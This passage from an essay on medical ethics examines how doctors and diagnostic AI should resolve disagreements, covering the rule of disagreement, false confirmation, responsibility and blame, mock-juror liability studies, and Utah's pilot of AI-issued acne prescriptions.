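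The example also supports the rule for a reason that does not depend on responsibility. Suppose a second doctor, also right 80% of the time and independently of the other two, settles the 260 disagreements. She would be right in 208 of them, whereas the AI would be right in 180. Across all 1,000 patients, the rule would produce 928 correct answers, compared with 900 for the AI alone and 800 for the first doctor alone. In practice the advantage would probably be smaller, because disputed cases tend to be hard and doctors with similar training make similar errors. If the second doctor were right in fewer than 69% of the disputed cases, the clinic would do better to follow the AI.

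We can also estimate what the first doctor would learn by arguing with the AI if it gave way to good and bad arguments as often as GPT-4o did. Her chance of being right would rise from 31% to only about 57% if the AI gave way, and fall to about 4% if it kept to its answer. The exact figures mean little, because the estimate combines invented accuracies with results from exam questions. But when an AI gives way easily, the doctor learns more if it keeps to its answer than if it gives way.

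### When the doctor and the AI agree

Under the rule, nobody examines a diagnosis on which the doctor and the AI agree. Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs justification too. Two experts can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons or by coincidence, and they find this out only by comparing reasons. A doctor can't compare reasons with an opaque AI, whether it agrees or disagrees. Jongsma and Sand conclude that the rule should also require a second doctor when the first doctor and the AI agree. Diagnosis would then take longer than it did without AI, which they see as a possible reason to reject the rule.

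Kempt and Nagel could accept that agreement and disagreement both need justification but deny that they need it equally. In the example with independent errors, agreement raises the doctor's chance of being right from 80% to 97%, and disagreement lowers it to 31%. If second doctors are scarce, it makes sense to send them to the 260 cases where the doctor and the AI disagree.

This answer becomes weaker as the doctor and the AI share more errors. In the table, the number of wrong diagnoses that nobody examines rises from 20 to 50. In the extreme case, where the doctor also misdiagnoses every patient the AI misdiagnoses, the two are right in 800 of the 900 cases on which they agree, or 89%, which is slightly below the AI's own accuracy. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, call agreement on a wrong answer "false confirmation"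 and warn that it can make a doctor more confident in her error. A clinic could guard against this by having a second doctor review a random sample of agreements, which would take far less work than reviewing them all.

Adding more AI systems would be a poor substitute. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), Zhu, Gu and colleagues examined systems in which several language-model agents discuss a case before giving a joint answer. In 98% of cases, agents repeated their initial views instead of returning to the evidence, and in 5% the group suppressed a correct minority view.

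Breast screening offers a test of how well people settle disagreements between a radiologist and an AI. In Britain, two people normally read each mammogram, and their disagreements can go to arbitration. A study described in Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* compared this procedure with one in which an AI replaced the second reader but people still arbitrated. According to the abstract on cancer.fr, the study used past records of 50,000 women from two screening centres, and 22 readers examined the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. After arbitration, the procedure with AI was no worse than the one with two human readers, within a 5% margin, at both detecting cancer and clearing women without it.

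This procedure closely resembles the rule of disagreement, and the result covers agreements as well as conflicts. Any false confirmations were therefore not common enough to push overall performance outside the margin. The study also bears on Jongsma and Sand's concern about efficiency. Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* (2026) notes that a third expert had to step in more often than with two human readers. Imperial College London, which took part in the research, still reports that AI cut reading time by almost a third in one part of the study. But British screening already used two readers per mammogram. Where a doctor normally works alone, the AI replaces nobody, and every conflict adds work. The arbiters were rereading old cases, so their decisions did not affect anyone's treatment.

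### Disagreement about treatment

Screening suits the rule because the question is narrow and there is usually time for another opinion. Pozzi and colleagues test the rule on a harder case. A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a rapid heartbeat. A scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a clot in a lung artery. The patient has had gastrointestinal bleeding before, so blood thinners carry an unusually high risk, and guidelines do not settle whether a clot this small needs them. A hypothetical AI that performs about as well as doctors recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, the doctor in the story, prefers close monitoring without drugs.

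Pozzi and colleagues argue against calling another doctor because treatment works only if it starts promptly, so a delay could harm the patient. The second doctor might also propose a third treatment, such as a drug that dissolves clots, and leave Parker with more disagreement. Pozzi and colleagues would rather Parker ask where the disagreement comes from. She has seen that the patient is stable and heard the patient's fear of bleeding, while the AI may have relied mainly on the scan. She and the AI may also weigh the risks of clotting and bleeding differently. Parker might then choose a short course of blood thinners, which draws on the AI's advice without following it completely.

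Kempt and Nagel could reply that their rule covers diagnoses, and that Parker and the AI agree on the diagnosis. Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge this but think the rule extends to treatment. If it does, urgency could justify departing from it. Kempt and Nagel already allow an exception when no doctor is available, because the need for care outweighs their concerns about responsibility. Some of the responses Pozzi and colleagues recommend, such as gathering more evidence or repeating a diagnostic procedure, also take time.

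A more serious difficulty is that the second doctor may make a third proposal. A third opinion always produces a majority on a yes-or-no question, but it may not when there are several possible treatments. The second doctor could still help Parker weigh the options, including the short course. That compromise may not be the safest choice, because if the clot needs no treatment, a short course would add a risk of bleeding without any benefit.

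Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol can handle every kind of disagreement, because the sources are too varied and both sides may be wrong, or right for different reasons. This is a reason against any rule that decides in advance whose view prevails. The rule of disagreement decides only whom the doctor must consult, and she and a colleague can look for the source of the conflict together as well as she could alone. A clinic could therefore keep the rule as a default for diagnoses and exempt emergencies. Without any default, a busy doctor would have to decide each time whether to ask a colleague, and she might be least inclined to ask when she was confident but wrong.

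## Who decides, who must give reasons and who is to blame

Consulting a colleague can help a doctor think a conflict through, but someone still has to settle on a diagnosis. Kempt and colleagues give that task to the doctor in charge because she can answer for the decision, not because she is more likely than the software to be right.

### The argument for the doctor's final say

The argument starts from disagreements between people. If two colleagues cannot agree and one of them breaks the tie and goes ahead, we hold that person responsible for the outcome. Software cannot take on responsibility in this way. Step by step, the argument is:

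1. When a doctor and a system disagree, someone must be responsible for the decision that follows.
2. Only someone whom others can hold responsible should have the last word.
3. Software has no interest in whether a decision is wrong and suffers nothing if it is, so nobody can hold it responsible.
4. Patients, colleagues and courts can hold the doctor responsible.
5. The doctor should therefore be the sole decision-maker.

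Kempt and colleagues call the resulting authority the doctor's "prerogative to be wrong". Suppose the doctor decides that the third patient has no cancer, and a tumour appears a year later. The prerogative entitled her to decide against the system, even though it was right, but she must still answer for the decision.

The premise about software is the hardest to dispute. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, argue that a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and take responsibility, and that AI does none of these. On a rival view they consider, moral standing depends on a thing's relations with others rather than on inner properties such as free will. They reply that the relation that matters in medicine is the face-to-face meeting with a patient. That would exclude many radiologists, who seldom meet the people whose scans they read.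 But the premise does not need a full theory of moral agency. Software cannot lose a licence, pay compensation or regret having harmed someone, so holding it responsible would mean little.

The premises show that some person must be responsible for every decision, but it does not follow that the doctor must make each one, because others could be responsible. An implanted defibrillator shocks the heart when it detects a dangerous rhythm, without anyone approving the shock. If it misfires, we hold the manufacturer and the medical team responsible. A hospital could likewise decide to follow an AI's reading on one narrow question and take responsibility for that policy.

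Kempt and colleagues mention engineers only briefly, as others who might take responsibility in the diagnostic process. In a European survey of radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

A better argument for the doctor is that developers and hospital managers make their choices before they know anything about the patient, whereas she decides knowing the patient's history. Patients also seem to want an identifiable person to answer to them. Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, interviewed 16 patients and 11 doctors at a Belgian hospital, who consistently placed responsibility with doctors. The 20 British health professionals in Cooper, Haroon and colleagues'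 *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (2025) wanted an experienced clinician to make the final decision, and wanted to see the rationale for the AI's recommendation. These findings count against leaving responsibility with a distant company, though small interview studies cannot settle a moral question.

The doctor's prerogative to overrule the AI can harm patients. In the earlier example with independent errors, 100 more patients in every 1,000 would get a wrong answer if she always kept to her own diagnosis than if she always deferred to the AI. Kempt and colleagues could reply that giving her this right is not advising her to use it. But then something must limit how she uses it, and in their account that is a duty to give reasons.

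### Reasons for overruling the system

Kempt and colleagues think that any diagnosis a system suggests should meet a baseline of reasonableness. If it does, the doctor may not simply discard it, just as she may not discard a colleague's second opinion. Offering to take full responsibility does not release her from this duty. That seems right, since her taking the blame does not help a patient whose cancer went untreated. Omeljančiuk and colleagues similarly hold that a doctor fails professionally if she declines, without justification, to use a tool that demonstrably reduces errors.

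The paper does not specify what an adequate reason would be. "I reached a different diagnosis" cannot be enough, because that is all a doctor has in a merely perceived disagreement. A better reason would be that the suspicious shadow is a scar from an earlier operation, or that the developers never tested the software on patients like this one.

This duty creates a tension in the text. The abstract lists a shift in the burden of proof towards doctors among the harms to avoid. In Section 4, Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel concede that their argument "does shift the burden of justification", though on ethical rather than epistemic grounds. Yet their conclusion describes the account as "not shifting the burden of justification towards physicians".

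The distinction between epistemic and ethical grounds for the shift is meant to help. If the shift were epistemic, the doctor would have to defend her diagnosis because the system's might be more accurate. If it is ethical, she owes the patient serious consideration of all the good evidence, whichever diagnosis turns out to be right. On a charitable reading, the paper's conclusion rules out only the epistemic shift.

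The ethical and epistemic demands are hard to separate, however. Kempt and colleagues write that the doctor is "epistemically obligated" to take the system's diagnosis into consideration, and the diagnosis deserves consideration because it is evidence about the patient. The distinction also does little to reduce the reluctance they feared, because a doctor who expects to have to defend an unusual diagnosis may keep it to herself whether the demand is ethical or epistemic.

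A lower standard of justification would help more. It could require the doctor to explain what she saw and why it persuaded her, without requiring her to show that the system is wrong. She could not show that in a meaningful disagreement, because the evidence does not settle which of them is right.

The duty to give reasons could also apply whichever way the doctor decides. A doctor who thinks a lump is harmless but orders a biopsy because the software flagged it exposes her patient to a needle and days of worry, and she owes reasons for that too. Kempt and colleagues discuss reasons only for rejecting the system's diagnosis. If she had to give reasons in every conflict, deferring to the system would no longer be the easier option.

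### Responsible but not to blame

Kempt and colleagues distinguish blame from role responsibility, which a person has because of their position. The doctor in charge is responsible for a misdiagnosis because she is in charge, and the law often requires this. Blame is a moral attitude towards her that depends on how she acted. If she used the best available knowledge and technology, she may be responsible without being blameworthy. She would still have to tell the patient what happened and correct the treatment.

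They illustrate this with two doctors who both make a wrong diagnosis. One consulted a decision support system and the other did not. Kempt and colleagues find it plausible to blame the first doctor less, because she followed her duty to include as many perspectives as the clinical process allows, while the second refused to. They add that we may even praise doctors who use such systems within legal and ethical guidelines.

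The word "refused" matters, because a doctor whose hospital has no such system, or only a poor one, has not neglected anything. The example also omits the system's diagnosis. A doctor who consulted the system has a good excuse if it made the same error she did. But if it was right and she overruled it, many people would blame her more than a doctor who never consulted it, because she had the correct answer in front of her.

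Kempt and colleagues do not settle how much blame a doctor deserves when she disagrees with the system and is wrong. They suggest that a doctor deserves less blame for a wrong diagnosis if the system agreed with it, but they also want doctors to be able to disagree "without the pressure of being blamed" if they are wrong. If agreement reduces blame and disagreement does not, that pressure remains, and a cautious doctor will agree. The account would be more consistent if blame depended on how carefully the doctor decided, and if consulting the system counted as care whether or not she followed it.

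### What mock jurors think

Mock jurors do not reliably see it that way. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 participants judged an invented malpractice case. They considered a radiologist who missed an abnormality more culpable if an AI had detected it. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, said that missing something the AI had caught could be worse for radiologists than missing it with no AI involved.

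Participants judged the radiologist less harshly when they were told how often the AI was wrong, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. Their response was sensible. Most of the growths the software flagged in the earlier radiomics example were harmless, and a juror who knows this can see why a careful doctor might dismiss a flag.

The researchers then used the same invented case to test whether the radiologist's way of working made a difference. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that nearly 75% of mock jurors thought a radiologist who read the scan once had failed in the duty of care, while 53%, still a majority, thought so of one who read it twice. The error was the same, so jurors may have been responding to visible care, which would fit an account that ties blame to how the doctor decided. AJMC (2026) notes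 that nobody knows whether a second reading would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality. Grayson Baird, a co-author, thinks radiologists have an incentive to go along with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high".

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) studied a decision about treatment. The study, run in 2023 and 2024, included German doctors as well as laypeople, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas American courts use juries. Everyone read about Ella, an ovarian cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. The researchers randomly varied whether the hospital's AI had recommended the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and whether the doctor had accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7,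 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| Dose given | AI's advice | American laypeople (1,202) | German doctors (248) | German laypeople (1,358) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Accepted | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of contradicting the AI. The doctor who contradicted it got the lower rating in all six comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in four. But the differences were small, at most about three quarters of a point, and every average rating was above the midpoint of the scale, even though the patient was harmed in every version. Participants therefore tolerated some error from doctors, though slightly less when the doctors had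 contradicted the AI.

Tacconelli and colleagues group the results by what the AI recommended. Rejecting standard advice lowered the ratings, while accepting or rejecting nonstandard advice made no meaningful difference. They conclude that doctors have more discretion when the advice is nonstandard. It is unclear which situation is closer to a meaningful disagreement about a diagnosis, where there may be no standard answer to support either choice.

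Fear of lawsuits does not always stop doctors from disagreeing with medical AI. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* describes radiologists in Britain's National Health Service who worked with software that prioritised chest X-rays. Some were wary of contradicting it at first, but they soon became comfortable overriding it and came to expect no more liability problems than before. They pointed out that they knew the patient's history and had seen earlier images, while the software analysed only the current X-ray.

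### Responsibility without control

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, *BMJ*, May 2026) criticises the whole practice of relying on a doctor to check AI output. It describes a doctor who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags the cyst as highly suspicious. Accepting the output could lead to unnecessary and harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and she may be liable for the delay if the lump proves to be cancer.

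Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that the American and European authorities and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. They argue that this shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors, who already work at the limits of their time and attention. The recommendation also assumes that doctors can reliably catch the errors of complex software while caring for patients. The experiment with planted errors in mammogram gradings gives reason to doubt this. Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, writes that giving physicians final responsibility "poorly reflects the reality" of modern medicine. *Who's really in the loop?*, a paper in *The Lancet*, adds that such oversight places responsibility on individuals and obscures the role of institutions.

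Kempt and colleagues can answer some of this. On their argument, the doctor has to decide what to do for one patient but does not have to guarantee that the software is safe. She cannot tell from a single thyroid whether a tool flags too many cysts, but a developer or hospital with thousands of records can. Kempt and colleagues can also say that a doctor misled by a hidden malfunction is responsible for the diagnosis but not to blame for it.

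Kempt and colleagues leave liability to further work, which is limited comfort to a doctor facing a lawsuit. They write that doctors *alone* should not be fully blameworthy for a misdiagnosis that came from working with a system, but they do not say who else should be. In a meaningful disagreement there may be nobody to blame, since a wrong diagnosis can be bad luck. If the system malfunctions, the developer may be to blame for testing it badly, or the hospital for buying it carelessly. A Belgian radiologist interviewed by Koshmanova and colleagues raised the problem of bearing final liability for a system that doctors can neither modify nor audit. To meet the objection, Kempt and colleagues' account would need to make developers answerable for error rates, and hospitals for choosing the system and giving doctors enough time to check it.

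### Software with the last word

In October 2026, a pilot in Utah began to put into practice what Kempt and colleagues had set aside as speculative. An app from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne to adults. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone, and the software selects a treatment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the software can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne.

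Doctors' involvement shrinks in three stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out as the company describes them:

1. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently review and approve each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions directly, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
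3. After that, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the software escalates.

ASCO AI in Oncology gives a different schedule, with one doctor at the first stage, daily reviews at the second and weekly samples at the third. ABC News reports that the company needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval before it can advance.

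At the first stage the software is an integrative system, because a doctor must approve everything that reaches a patient. At the second stage, the software makes the final decision in cases where the patient gets the prescription. Prescribing acne cream is very different from diagnosing cancer, but the change from integrative to autonomous could take as little as four weeks.

Others had already objected to this kind of arrangement. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend an earlier pilot, in which AI renews existing prescriptions, and complained that nobody had consulted it. The advocacy group Public Citizen warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that staged pilots make human review "episodic rather than continuous". Nolla did work with the medical board before its launch. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a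 state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, so the software may still need federal approval as a medical device.

If a doctor must be the sole decision-maker, the second stage is unacceptable. Utah's agreement with Nolla (Utah Department of Commerce, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) instead makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service. It also forbids terms of use that limit the company's legal liability for harm from the AI's outputs. This does more to meet Toro-Tobon and colleagues' complaint than anything in Kempt and colleagues' paper, and it shows that someone can be liable for a prescription that no doctor chose.

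Holding someone liable does not give the patient a person who judged their case and can explain the choice. Patients can message a doctor through the app, but after the first stage that doctor may be seeing the prescription for the first time. This may be good enough for a mild skin treatment, but it would be much harder to accept for a cancer diagnosis, where the patient may want to know why the doctor ruled out another explanation.

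When doctors review only a sample of prescriptions afterwards, many disagreements can also go unnoticed. Suppose doctors would disagree with 5% of prescriptions, the most that the target allows. They would dispute 50 of 1,000 prescriptions at the third stage, but a 10% sample would uncover only about five of these, plus any that led to a side effect or an escalation. The agreement target also counts every conflict against the software, whether the software malfunctioned, the doctor made a mistake or both were reasonable. Because doctors at the first stage review a finished prescription instead of writing their own, some of their agreement may be deference.
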